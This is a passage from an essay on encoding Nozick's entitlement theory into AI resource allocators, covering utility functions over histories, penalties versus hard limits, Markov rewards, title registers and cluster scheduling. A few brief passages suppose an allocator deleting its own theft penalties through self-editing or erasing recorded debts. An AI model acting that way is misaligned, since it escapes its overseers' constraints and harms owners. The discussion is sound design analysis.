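A designer could try to build constraints into a system's goal instead of adding them separately. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*, which means restating a moral theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the usual method, which James Dreier gave in 1993. It counts the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant among the action's consequences, and ranks outcomes accordingly. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad result.

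For entitlement, the score has to depend on the whole history h, since a final distribution doesn't show who stole what. A simple version is

U(h) = W(h) − K × V(h)

where W is total welfare at the end, V is the number of rights violations along the way, and K is the penalty for each. If welfare is one point per coin and K is 10, the history in which Ben gives Ana 2 of their ten coins scores 10, and the history in which she steals them scores 0. So a function of histories can separate the gift from the theft.

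Most of the work in specifying this utility function lies in defining V, because counting violations requires principles that Nozick never formulated. The formula also gives no reason to return stolen coins, because once Ana has taken them, V is 1 whether or not she gives them back. A designer could count only unrepaired thefts, but then an allocator could take coins without penalty as long as it returned them later. The formula would need two penalties, one for each theft and another for each theft that remains unrepaired.

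### One theft to prevent two

Suppose two burglars are about to rob Ben and Carl. An allocator can stop both by hiring a guard, but only with coins it takes from Ana without her consent. Total welfare will be 30 either way, and K is 10.

| | Counting everyone's thefts | Counting only the allocator's thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Ana's coins | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Leaves them alone | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 0 = 30 |

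If the allocator counts everyone's thefts, it robs Ana. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", because minimising violations has replaced maximising happiness as the goal. Raising K to 1,000 makes the problem worse, because robbing Ana then scores 1,000 points more than not robbing her, instead of 10.

Sen thought that theories of rights should allow some trade-offs of this kind. In "Rights and Agency" (1982), he proposed *goal-rights systems*, which include the fulfilment and violation of rights among the goals used to judge states of affairs. In his example, a gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna can find out where to warn him only by breaking into Charles's room. A strict side constraint forbids the break-in, which is hard to accept. The example is a good reason to give a beating more weight than a break-in, which V does not do, but a weaker reason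 to let Donna commit one break-in to prevent two others like it.

The table's last column uses an *agent-relative ranking*, which can differ from agent to agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the usual rationale: a bystander has no reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank keeping his word above preventing two other people from breaking theirs. An allocator with such a ranking leaves Ana's coins alone. But the penalty for unrepaired thefts must cover other people's thefts too, or the allocator would have no reason to return what Ana stole from Ben.

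Counting only the allocator's own thefts wouldn't stop it from robbing Ana today to avoid robbing two people tomorrow. If a faulty update will make it rob those two people unless it uses Ana's coins for repairs, robbing her scores 20 and leaving her alone scores 10. A *time-relative* ranking counts only the thefts the allocator commits now, so robbing her still scores 20, but leaving her alone scores 30.

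A commenter in the forum thread *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* points out that this requires a new function at almost every moment. That could be dangerous in an AI that can edit its own code, because today's function puts no weight on tomorrow's thefts. If some of those thefts would raise welfare, the AI has a reason to delete the penalty for them in advance.

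The time-relative ranking may also be wrong. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) describes Joe, who has promised to help three friends move house but can help either Mark or both Bill and Frank. Most people would tell him to break his promise to Mark. But Frances Kamm imagines a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a bystander and puts the body over it. A ranking by the number of people he kills favours shooting, which seems monstrous. Portmore replies that the ranking should count how often he treats people as mere means. He has already treated the five that way and can't undo it, but he can still spare the bystander. A designer who accepted this reply would count a theft when the allocator starts it, not when the victim loses the money.

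The word "own" also needs a definition. If an allocator runs as a thousand copies, someone must decide whether one copy may steal to stop two others from stealing.

### How large should the penalty be?

With any finite K, a large enough gain in welfare will lead the allocator to steal. At K = 10, it would steal to gain 11 points. The gain need not go to anyone in serious need. Suppose that taking a coin from Ben lowers his welfare by 1 point and raises the welfare of a million other people by 0.00002 points each. The net gain is 19 points, which exceeds K, so the allocator takes the coin. Nozick rejected this kind of adding up of benefits across separate persons.

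A very high K would limit theft to emergencies, and Nozick himself left open whether people may break constraints to avert a catastrophe. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, argues that Nozick's chapter on constraints slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If he is right, the separateness of persons may support a high K but not an infinite one.

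Dreier's method turns an absolute constraint into a *lexical* penalty: the allocator ranks histories by their violations first and considers welfare only to break ties. This works well when the allocator can predict with certainty what will happen, which it usually can't.

Suppose the system can release one of two blocks of idle computing time, block A to a hospital or block B to a games studio. The ownership records are nearly perfect, but there is a tiny chance that either block belongs to somebody who never agreed to its release. If the penalty K for a violation is finite, the expected score for releasing a block is the welfare gain minus K times the chance of a violation.

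| Option | Welfare gain | Chance of a violation | Expected score at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release block A | 50 | 2 in a million | 49.998 |
| Release block B | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.999 |
| Release neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 1,000 the allocator gives the hospital its time. With an infinite K it releases neither block. If withholding the time also carried a risk, say 3 in a million, because an owner might be waiting for it, the allocator with an infinite K would release block B and give up 49 points of welfare to avoid an extra one-in-a-million chance of theft. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that agents that violate the axiom of continuity can change their decisions in unintuitive ways as probabilities shift. Lexical penalties violate this axiom because no gain in welfare can outweigh any chance of theft, however small.

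An obvious repair is to ignore risks below some threshold. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue against this in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). They imagine a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him. You may shoot if he means to kill them, but never if he is innocent, and you can't be sure which he is.

Suppose a rule permits you to shoot a skier when the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent. If two skiers each have an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, the rule permits you to shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. An allocator would face this problem constantly. If each of its transfers had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of violating someone's rights, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation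 in 1,000 transfers.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, so the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces. Neither skier faces a 7.8 per cent risk of being shot while innocent. This reply fits Nozick's emphasis on the separateness of persons. But it permits an allocator to make a million transfers even when it expects to wrong a thousand owners.

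Others include the risk in the constraint. Portmore describes a rule against taking a chance n of killing an innocent person unless the act saves at least n × 1,000 lives. The rule would forbid spinning a wheel that would save 499 people but had a 50 per cent chance of killing a bystander, and would allow it if the wheel would save 500. This avoids the skier problem, because two risky acts together also save more people. But it trades risk against lives at a fixed rate, just as a finite penalty would, so the constraint is no longer very absolutist.

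A Kantian might deny that the constraint involves probabilities. On the view Schroeder describes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, people are obligated to act on certain principles, and an act either follows the principle or it doesn't. An allocator could follow the rule "never move a holding without a recorded authorization" with near certainty. The risk would then lie in the records, since a skilful forgery satisfies the rule.

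A compromise is also possible if welfare has an upper limit. If welfare can only run from 0 to 100, a theft penalty K of 101 forbids every certain theft, while a one-in-a-million risk of theft barely lowers expected utility. But the allocator would accept a 50 per cent chance of robbing Ben for a gain of 51, because the expected penalty is only 50.5.

### Which theories fit a single ranking?

Brown asks which moral theories amount to maximising exactly one ranking of outcomes, complete and free of cycles. He proves that a theory does so if and only if it meets three conditions:

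- *Agent neutrality*: if an outcome is right for one person to choose from a set, it is right for anyone else choosing from that set.
- *No dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Here is how four versions of the entitlement theory do, on the assumption that people can always avoid committing a theft:

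| Version | Agent neutrality | No dilemmas | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise everyone's violations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never steal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never steal, and repay every debt in full | No | No | Yes |
| Never steal, except when you have no other way to survive | No | Yes | No |

The ban on stealing is not agent-neutral because it requires Ana to choose the world in which only Ben steals over the world in which only she does, and requires Ben to choose the reverse. Brown doesn't think agent-relative rankings solve this. What Ana and Ben should each do never depends on how her outcomes compare with his, so many different combined rankings fit the theory equally well, and there is no single "good" for everyone to maximise. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to show that all morality is about promoting the good, but it hardly matters to a designer who needs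 one function for one allocator.

Dilemmas are a more serious problem for a utility function. Suppose an allocator has 10 coins but owes Ana and Ben 10 each, because its previous operator robbed them. If both debts are absolute, everything it can do is wrong. Martin Peterson would represent this with a circular ranking, in which each option is worse than some other. A utility function can't do that, because it ranks options by assigning them numbers, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. A rule that the coins be divided equally would remove the dilemma, but the designer would have to get that rule from a theory of rectification, because the utility function can't supply it.

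Dominance fails in a case adapted from Joel Feinberg. A hiker is caught in a blizzard near Ben's locked cabin. She may break in to save her life, but she may also respect the lock and risk freezing. If a public hut next door is open, breaking in becomes wrong, though she may still stay outside. No fixed ranking of breaking in and staying outside gives both answers, because both acts are permissible when the hut is shut but only staying outside remains so when it is open. A designer could treat "breaking in when the hut is open" and "breaking in when it is shut" as different outcomes, but the ranking would then depend on what else the hiker could have done.

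### Owners have options, allocators have duties

The hiker is hard to represent because she can choose whether to save herself. A rescue robot with a duty to save her, while infringing other people's rights as little as possible, would be easier to represent. It ranks the hut first, the cabin second and leaving her outside last, and this one ranking gives the right answer whether the hut is open or shut.

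Ordinary ownership involves the same difference. Suppose Ben has a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Ben may take the aspirin or give it away. If he maximises W − KV, he must take it, since that relieves more pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to restore his choice by ranking outcomes twice, once by everyone's welfare and once by the welfare of everyone except him. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both, so he may do either.

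But under Nozick's theory, Ben also has the right to flush the aspirin down the sink, which is worse on both lists. To represent an owner's rights, a function would have to drop W and give the same score to every act that violates no rights. That function would be correct, but it would not help Ben choose among those acts.

An allocator that manages other people's property needs less freedom. If Ben tells it to send 2 coins to Ana, it should send them. If he gives no instruction, it should leave his coins alone, and if it holds stolen coins, it should return them. In each case one act is required, and the designer can rank it first. Where the allocator has discretion, such as over which of two authorized payments to make first, the designer can use welfare to break the tie.

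### Is the restatement a gimmick?

Nozick anticipated this strategy in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (1968). For any theory of which acts are wrong, he notes, you can define a function that equals 0 for wrong acts and 1 for all others, so that anyone who follows the theory maximises the function. He calls such functions "gimmicky". In a footnote to the third chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he applies the same word to giving one's *own* violations infinite negative weight. He thought a careful definition of constraint views should exclude such tricks for turning them into end-state views.

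The trick also works for agents that have no morals. As another commenter in the forum thread observes, a function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else fits any agent. Even a program that steals maximises such a function, so the fact that an AI's behaviour fits some utility function is no evidence about whether it respects property.

A function adds less to an absolute constraint the more closely it copies that constraint, so this objection is weaker against W − KV with a stated K. That formula has testable consequences. For example, when K is 10, the allocator will steal for a gain of 11 but not for a gain of 9.

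Another objection is that the restatement explains things backwards. W. D. Ross held that if broken promises are bad, that is only because it is wrong to break them. Likewise, Ana's theft seems bad because it wrongs Ben, and Ben's claim doesn't depend on how anyone ranks histories. Portmore answers that a ranking can be an intermediate step in the explanation. Ben's value as a person gives the allocator a duty to respect him, that duty shapes which outcomes it should prefer, and those preferences determine what it should do. This is coherent, but the explanation then rests on Ben's value as a person, and a believer in side constraints could derive the rule directly from that value, without a ranking.

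Daniel Muñoz, in "The Rejection of Consequentializing" (2021), doubts that the ranking keeps what made consequentialism attractive. In his view, the theory appeals because it looks only at outcomes, which leaves no important difference between killing and letting die. Ranking killing as worse than letting die gives up that idea, and so would ranking one's own thefts as worse than thefts one fails to prevent.

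Dreier replies to such worries that a theory and its restatement are one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schroeder disagrees. A theory can include both a duty to promote happiness, which comes in degrees, and constraints, which sort acts into permitted and forbidden. Calling both "goodness" hides a real difference.

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, objects that some theories judge acts partly by the agent's reasons. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because that is less trouble than stealing it. An Aristotelian would say that the gangster does the just thing without acting justly, and a ranking of outcomes that omits his reasons can't express this. Hurley argues that a ranking that included them would merely reproduce the Aristotelian theory. This objection barely weakens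 the restatement of entitlement, because the gangster's reasons for paying don't affect the café owner's title to the money.

### What follows for design

If one allocator faces no dilemmas and its duties fit a stable ranking, maximising some utility function over histories will reproduce the behaviour those duties require. An allocator can therefore maximise a utility function and still respect entitlements. That doesn't mean a designer should write the rules as a utility function, or that a machine trained on examples would learn the right one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility theory is little help in predicting how AI systems will behave, and that agents can be designed without one coherent set of preferences over everything.

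*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps norms separate from utility by searching for the policy with the highest utility among those that satisfy the norms. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) represents a moral code as a set of good histories and requires an agent with a good history to choose a good action. This closely resembles Nozick's account of just steps from a just start, and it has the same gap, since a designer would still have to specify what the agent should do after a history has gone wrong.

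The choice between a penalty and a separate constraint matters most when the allocator makes mistakes. Suppose the penalty K is 100 and the allocator overestimates the welfare gain from a theft as 150 when it is 15. It would steal despite the penalty, but a separate constraint would stop it, provided that it recognizes the act as theft. If it doesn't, neither design protects the owner.

Schroeder adds a practical warning from health economics. Many economists who measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years agree that it matters who gets the benefits of treatment. But the simplest version of their method ignores distribution, and Christopher Murray, who helped develop the measure, would add an ethical adjustment only if there was near-consensus on it, so the adjustment for distribution stayed out. A design team that starts with W could treat property rights the same way,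 leaving K at zero for every kind of claim whose weight its members can't agree on.

An auditor who sees only the score also could not identify acts that Schroeder calls "better-but-wrong", such as Robin Hood's thefts. With a K of 10, a theft that raises welfare by 8 gets a score of −2, the same as a lawful transfer that lowers welfare by 2. A designer who uses the formula should therefore have the allocator log W and V separately.

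## How can a machine be built to follow a rule that depends on the past?

Most learning allocators get a reward after each action rather than a score for a whole history. In reinforcement learning, an allocator learns to make the total of these rewards as large as possible, usually counting later ones a little less. The standard kind is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the state that follows. Suppose the state lists only Ana's 7 coins and Ben's 3. A Markov reward can penalize the allocator for stealing, because stealing is its current action. But, like a function of final distributions, it can't reward the allocator for reversing a theft Ana committed last week without also rewarding it for reversing a gift.

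### Tasks that a Markov reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies (rules that give an action for each state), as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid can choose any direction but must always move in that direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others.

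In another of their examples, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. This is easy to turn into a rule about fairness. Suppose an allocator has one block of computing time to give out on Monday and another on Tuesday. Ana and Ben should get one each, in either order, and the state records only the day. Write m for Monday's reward and t for Tuesday's, with a letter for who gets the block. Whatever the rewards are,

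(m_A + t_B) + (m_B + t_A) = (m_A + t_A) + (m_B + t_B)

The left side is the sum of the scores of the two fair policies, and the right side is the sum for the two policies that give one person both blocks. If both fair policies scored higher than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger, so no such reward exists.

A designer who doesn't care which fair policy the allocator learns can still reward it for choosing Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. This reward stops working if a manager gives out Monday's block, because the right choice on Tuesday then depends on whom the manager chose.

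Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a ranking of policies.

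The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If Tuesday's state records who got Monday's block, the allocator can earn a reward for choosing the other person. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples by building a richer state.

### A title register

The memory needed for an entitlement rule is a *title register*, which records who has the right to what. If every past step was just, the register only has to list current titles. Nozick's inductive definition derives each new title from an existing one and a just step, so a clerk who registers the sale of a house needs to know that the seller owns it, but not who owned it in 1950.

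After an injustice, the register has to keep unsettled claims as well as the list of titles. Suppose Ana and Ben have 5 coins each, and Ana steals 2 of Ben's and drops them into the sea. She still has 5 coins and Ben has 3, and each has title to every coin they hold. The list of titles doesn't show that she owes him anything.

Here is how the state changes when x coins move, provided that the giver or victim held them and had title to them:

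| Event | Coins held | Titles | Ana's debt to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gives Ana x coins | Ana +x, Ben −x | Ana +x, Ben −x | No change |
| Ana steals x coins from Ben | Ana +x, Ben −x | No change | +x |
| Ana returns x stolen coins | Ana −x, Ben +x | No change | −x |

If Ana has lost the stolen coins and repays Ben with her own, title to her coins passes to him too. Suppose each starts with 5 coins. If Ben gives Ana 2, she has title to 7 and no debt. If she steals 2 from him instead, each still has title to 5 and Ana owes Ben 2.

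A Markov reward can now treat the two cases differently by including one penalty whenever the allocator itself steals and another at every step for each coin of unsettled debt. The utility function over whole histories needed the same two penalties.

The allocator could avoid the second penalty by deleting the debt, so it shouldn't have permission to edit the register. The register should also keep its old entries. If someone discovers in 2030 that a sale from 2010 was forged, a list of current titles won't show which of them depend on that sale. Someone also has to set the amount of each debt, which for an old theft means estimating what would have happened without the theft.

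### Fairness at more than one moment

In most research on history-dependent allocation, the machine records only how much each person has received. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, country B gets none for the first two months.

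*Long-term fairness* is assessed only at the end of the process, so the two plans tie. *Periodic fairness* is assessed at regular intervals, such as every month, and *anytime fairness* after every step. *Bounded fairness* is assessed whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses. A designer can prefer the second plan under any of these except long-term fairness.

Alamdari and colleagues then prove that a finite memory added to the state can track how well each person has done if and only if two conditions hold. There must be finitely many possible results, and a machine with a fixed number of internal states must be able to work out the current one as events arrive. Titles to ten numbered coins meet these conditions, since two people can own them in only 1,024 ways. A debt that can grow forever does not, although a program that runs for a limited time can still store it.

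Memory makes learning slower, because the program has to learn what to do for each possible record. The FairQCM algorithm speeds up learning by reusing experience. Suppose the program gives Ana a doughnut when she has had 3 and Ben has had 5. Because the rule for updating the record is known, the program can also work out what would have happened if Ana had already had 4, and learn from both cases.

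In the main test of FairQCM, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers, each at the counter 80 per cent of the time. A doughnut is wasted if the program chooses someone who is absent. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of the customers' doughnut totals, after 1 is added to each. FairQCM scored higher than programs that stored the same totals without the extra learning, and higher than a neural network that learned what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation where the aim was to give two groups equal numbers of loans.

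Like the egalitarian who consults old payslips, these rules use only past amounts, so they are not historical principles in Nozick's sense. The framework is more general, because its measure of how each person is doing can also depend on past actions, so a designer could use it for unsettled claims.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that running totals keep growing, so a learning program keeps meeting records unlike any it has seen before. They propose shrinking the old total at every step:

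Z_t = γZ_(t−1) + u_t

Here u_t is what a person receives at step t, Z_t is the remembered total, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step and γ is 0.9, the remembered total never exceeds 10. A benefit loses half its weight in about 7 steps when γ is 0.9, and in about 69 steps when γ is 0.99.

The test had 10 simulated people and two items to give out at each step. Two people usually benefited more from an item than the others, so a program without memory kept favouring them. Programs that kept the full history did well over up to 500 steps, but over 10,000 steps they were no fairer than the program without memory. Programs that discounted the past still learned fair policies. A γ of 0.9 was enough when the reward depended on the product of everyone's totals, but a reward based on the lowest total needed 0.99.

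A program can also keep the numbers small without forgetting, by storing only how far each person is ahead of the person with the least. Alamdari and colleagues tested one that did this. Those gaps stay small as long as the policy is fair, and they are enough to compute a reward based on changes in the lowest total.

Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason for discounting. Suppose Alice is the only user for ten steps and then Bob joins. A program with perfect memory might give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. That seems a good reason to forget some of what she received, but not to forget a theft.

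Many legal systems let old claims lapse, usually through a *limitation period*, a deadline for going to court. Suppose Ana steals 100 coins from Ben. With a six-year limitation period, he can claim all 100 after five years and none after seven. If the claim instead has a half-life of two years, it is worth about 71 coins after one year, 18 after five and 9 after seven. Ana then saves about 29 coins by delaying repayment for a year, even if Ben sues promptly. A limitation period also keeps the register from filling up with old claims, since a program can store each claim with its date and delete it at the deadline.

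Nozick's definition doesn't include a deadline of either kind. Limitation periods are easier to defend as rules about evidence, because witnesses die and papers disappear. That defence is weaker for a machine with a complete and reliable log. Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people become more willing to forgive as time passes, but this is a reason to let Ben cancel the debt, not to have an allocator cancel it for him.

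### Penalties and hard limits

In the lending simulation, the program got a reward of −40 for granting a loan to someone who hadn't applied, and −400 if the bank missed its profit target after 40 steps. All the programs learned to meet the target. But a program may still break a rule if doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A program that learns by trial and error may also have to break the rule to discover the penalty. In this experiment, the programs chose actions at random at least a fifth of the time throughout training. Random actions do no harm in a simulation, but they would in a system that controlled people's bank accounts.

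A hard limit instead removes forbidden actions from the list of options. Before each step, the program checks the register to work out which actions are permitted, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. "Move x coins from Ben to Ana" would be on the list only if Ben had title to them and had authorized the transfer, or if he owed Ana at least that much. "Do nothing" would always be on the list.

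Removing forbidden actions from the allocator's options is closer to a side constraint than penalizing them is, because no gain in welfare can make them available again. It also limits only what the allocator does now, so the designer doesn't need an agent-relative or time-relative ranking. Some systems instead cap the expected total of violations, but a cap of one theft per thousand transfers still permits some theft.

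Hard limits aren't enough on their own. The bank's profit depends on whether borrowers repay, which the program doesn't control, so profit has to be a goal rather than a limit. And an allocator that never acts obeys every limit on taking but leaves Ana's debt to Ben unpaid. A designer could combine a hard limit on taking with a penalty for unsettled claims, or make repayment the only permitted action whenever the allocator holds stolen coins.

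### One hundred processors

Computing clusters already run rules that use different amounts of history. Suppose Ana and Ben each contribute 50 processors to a shared cluster of 100. Ben needed none yesterday, but today each of them wants all 100.

A scheduler that considers only current demands gives Ana and Ben 50 each. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended this approach to users who need different mixtures of resources. A user's *dominant share* is the largest fraction they use of any one resource, and the scheduler tries to make these shares equal. In an example from the paper, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. The scheduler runs three of her tasks and two of his, so she gets two-thirds of the memory and he gets two-thirds of the processors.

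"Dominant Resource Fairness: Fair Allocation of Multiple Resource Types" compares its allocation rule with a starting-gate principle, which gives both users half of everything and lets them trade in a perfectly competitive market. The market would use more of the cluster, but Ben could gain by lying. If he claimed that each task needed 2 GB of memory instead of 1, his share of the processors would rise from 55 to 60 per cent. Under dominant resource fairness, nobody can gain by misstating what their tasks need.

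*Fair-share scheduling* takes account of past use. Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on many research clusters, can lower the priority of people who have recently used more than their share. MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled* gives the formula used at Michigan State University:

F = 60,000 × 2^(−U/S)

U is a person's fraction of recent use and S is the share the university has assigned them. If Ana did all the recent computing and each person's share is one half, her score is 15,000 and Ben's is 60,000, so his jobs start first, other things being equal.

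At Michigan State, the record of past use decays with a half-life of one day. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of Slurm's documentation, gives a default of seven days. Administrators can instead reset everyone's usage to zero on a fixed date, such as the first of each month. A reset erases yesterday's use along with last month's, whereas a limitation period would exclude only the older use.

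Newer software for AI clusters has similar features. NVIDIA describes its version as giving the scheduler memory. According to Red Hat (2026), the job-queueing system Kueue has one method that starts jobs first for groups that have used less over time, and another that also stops running jobs. Someone who cares about foreseeable rules might prefer the first, since it never takes processors away from a running job.

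Credit schemes record the past more explicitly. In *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023), part of each user's share goes into a common pool, and everyone receives free credits in return. Users earn more credits when others borrow processors they have donated, and spend one credit for each processor they borrow. When processors are scarce, the users with the most credits get them first. In an example with three users whose average demand is the same, dividing the resource according to current demand gives one user 10 units over five rounds and another only 5, while Karma gives each of the three 8.

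When no share is guaranteed, Karma provably allocates resources in each round so that the lowest total any user has received so far is as high as possible. This is maximin applied to running totals, so Karma follows an end-state principle over a series of times, even though it seems to pay people back for what they lent.

*Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) proposes LendRecoup, a rule that treats credits more like debts. Each user owns a fixed number of processors, gains a credit for each one that others borrow, and has priority in reclaiming it later. Two possible versions of yesterday show the difference. Ana used either all 100 processors, including Ben's 50, or only her own 50 while his stood idle. The table shows what each rule does today in each case.

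| Rule | Ana borrowed Ben's 50 | Ben's 50 stood idle |
|---|---|---|
| Current demands | 50 each | 50 each |
| Fair-share scheduling | Ben's jobs start first | Ben's jobs start first |
| Karma, with half of each share guaranteed | Ana 25, Ben 75 | Ana 25, Ben 75 |
| LendRecoup | Ana 0, Ben 100 | 50 each |

Fair-share scheduling and Karma favour Ben in both cases because he has used less. LendRecoup favours him only if Ana borrowed from him. If his processors stood idle, she owes him nothing because she took nothing of his, and someone who believed in entitlements would agree.

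Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in a simulation of 50 users over 500 rounds, with demands taken from Google's records. Karma left about 36 per cent of users worse off than if they had kept their processors to themselves, although the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent on average. LendRecoup left nobody worse off. But they also prove that no rule that ignores users' names can protect lenders in this way, avoid waste and prevent users from gaining by lying, all at once. In their example, a user gains half a unit by pretending to need nothing in the first round.

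LendRecoup still lacks a central part of Nozick's theory, the right to transfer what one owns. Ben can use his credits but can't sell them to Carl or give them to Ana. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes credits in this line of research as non-tradable. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that such a scheme is attractive because wealthy users keep a systematic advantage when people can sell credits for money. An egalitarian will see that as a good reason to ban sales. Nozick would ask only whether the sellers were entitled to their credits and sold them freely.

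Purchased reservations come even closer. If Ana has bought 70 processors for Tuesday and Ben has bought 30, the scheduler needs a record of who bought what, but not of how much either has used. Slurm can support this because it considers jobs with advance reservations before it compares priority scores. The list of reservations works as a small title register. If Ana paid with a stolen card, the list also needs a record of what she owes and to whom.

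Fair-share scheduling can still be just, even on Nozick's theory, because a university that owns a cluster may lend it on whatever terms it likes. ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score* says that Arizona State's supercomputer is free for its staff, students and collaborators, so the scheduler doesn't override anyone's purchase. The same rule would be harder to defend if Ana had paid for her 50 processors and never agreed to pool them.

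## Who may claim what nobody owns when AI systems do the claiming?

If Ana bought her 50 processors, the chain of titles behind them begins with people who took sand, metal or land that nobody owned. On Earth, most of this happened long ago, but AI systems could soon help their owners claim things that nobody owns yet, such as metals in space and undiscovered drugs.

### Enough, and as good

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) contains the best-known account of how a first taking can be just. Locke holds that people own themselves and therefore their labour. A woman who gathers acorns in a common wood adds her labour to them, and they become hers without anyone's consent, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Locke compares this to drinking from a river that leaves plenty of water for everyone else. He adds that nobody may take more than they can use before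 it spoils.

Nozick distanced himself from Locke's condition about labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he jokingly asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the ocean comes to own it. But he kept a weaker version of the condition about other people, the Lockean proviso.

Read strictly, Locke's condition might forbid anyone to take a scarce thing. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to farm. Yves, who took the last plot, didn't leave enough for her, so he had no right to take it. But then Xavier, who came before him, left Yves no plot he could justly take, and so on back to the first farmer. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* argues for a reading on which almost no first taking of a natural resource satisfies the condition.

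Nozick asks instead whether the taking leaves others worse off overall. Zoe has lost the chance to claim land, but she may gain more from living among productive farms. If she doesn't, the owners can still satisfy the proviso by compensating her.

Two of Nozick's cases show how the proviso works. In the first, a man owns one of several water holes in a desert, and all the others dry up. Nozick holds that the man may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought isn't his fault. In the second, a medical researcher makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may need the drug as badly as travellers need water, but the researcher has taken nothing they would otherwise have had, so he doesn't violate the proviso.

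### One crater, three baselines

To apply the proviso, someone has to choose a baseline for "worse off." Suppose Ana's robot is the first to reach a crater of ice on the Moon, and she claims all of it. Ben's and Carl's robots arrive a week later. If nobody owned the ice, all three would dig wherever they liked and spoil much of it, and each would earn 10 a year. As sole owner, Ana runs one efficient mine and earns 66, while Ben and Carl earn 12 each by working for her. If the three had run the same mine together, each would have earned 30. The untouched crater would have rented for 45 a year at auction.

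| Baseline | What Ben can claim | What Ana owes him each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything left in common | An income of at least 10 | Nothing, because he already earns 12 |
| An equal share of natural resources | A third of the crater's rent of 45 | 15 |
| The best feasible alternative | An income of at least 30 | 18 |

Nozick is closest to the first row, but readers disagree about how much is left in common in the world he uses as a baseline. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that he compares people's lives with a world that never had private property in anything. Ben might be so poor in that world that Ana could pay him 4 a year and still satisfy the proviso. Others use a baseline in which only this crater has no owner, so she must leave him at least 10. The paper's best evidence for the lower baseline is Nozick's confidence that free markets will hardly ever violate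 the proviso. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* objects that a theory that judges particular acts should not compare whole systems.

Ben could also ask why he should compare his income only with what he would earn if nobody owned the ice. Natural Rights Libertarian interprets Nozick as allowing comparisons with other forms of ownership that might have developed, which is close to the table's last row. But if each person may choose the alternative that suits them best, Ben and Carl will each choose the one in which he owns the crater himself and earns 66, and no arrangement can give both of them that much. Picking one alternative therefore requires a rule, such as choosing the one that is best for the worst-off, and that is an end-state principle. The joint mine is also feasible only if Ana would still have sent her robot for an income of 30.

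### Left-libertarian shares

Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves but think everyone has some equal claim to the value of natural resources. In *Left-Libertarianism*, Vallentyne (2012) argues that Nozick's proviso requires too little compensation. No human being made the ice, so Ana has no reason to expect to keep all the benefit that remains after she ensures Ben is no worse off.

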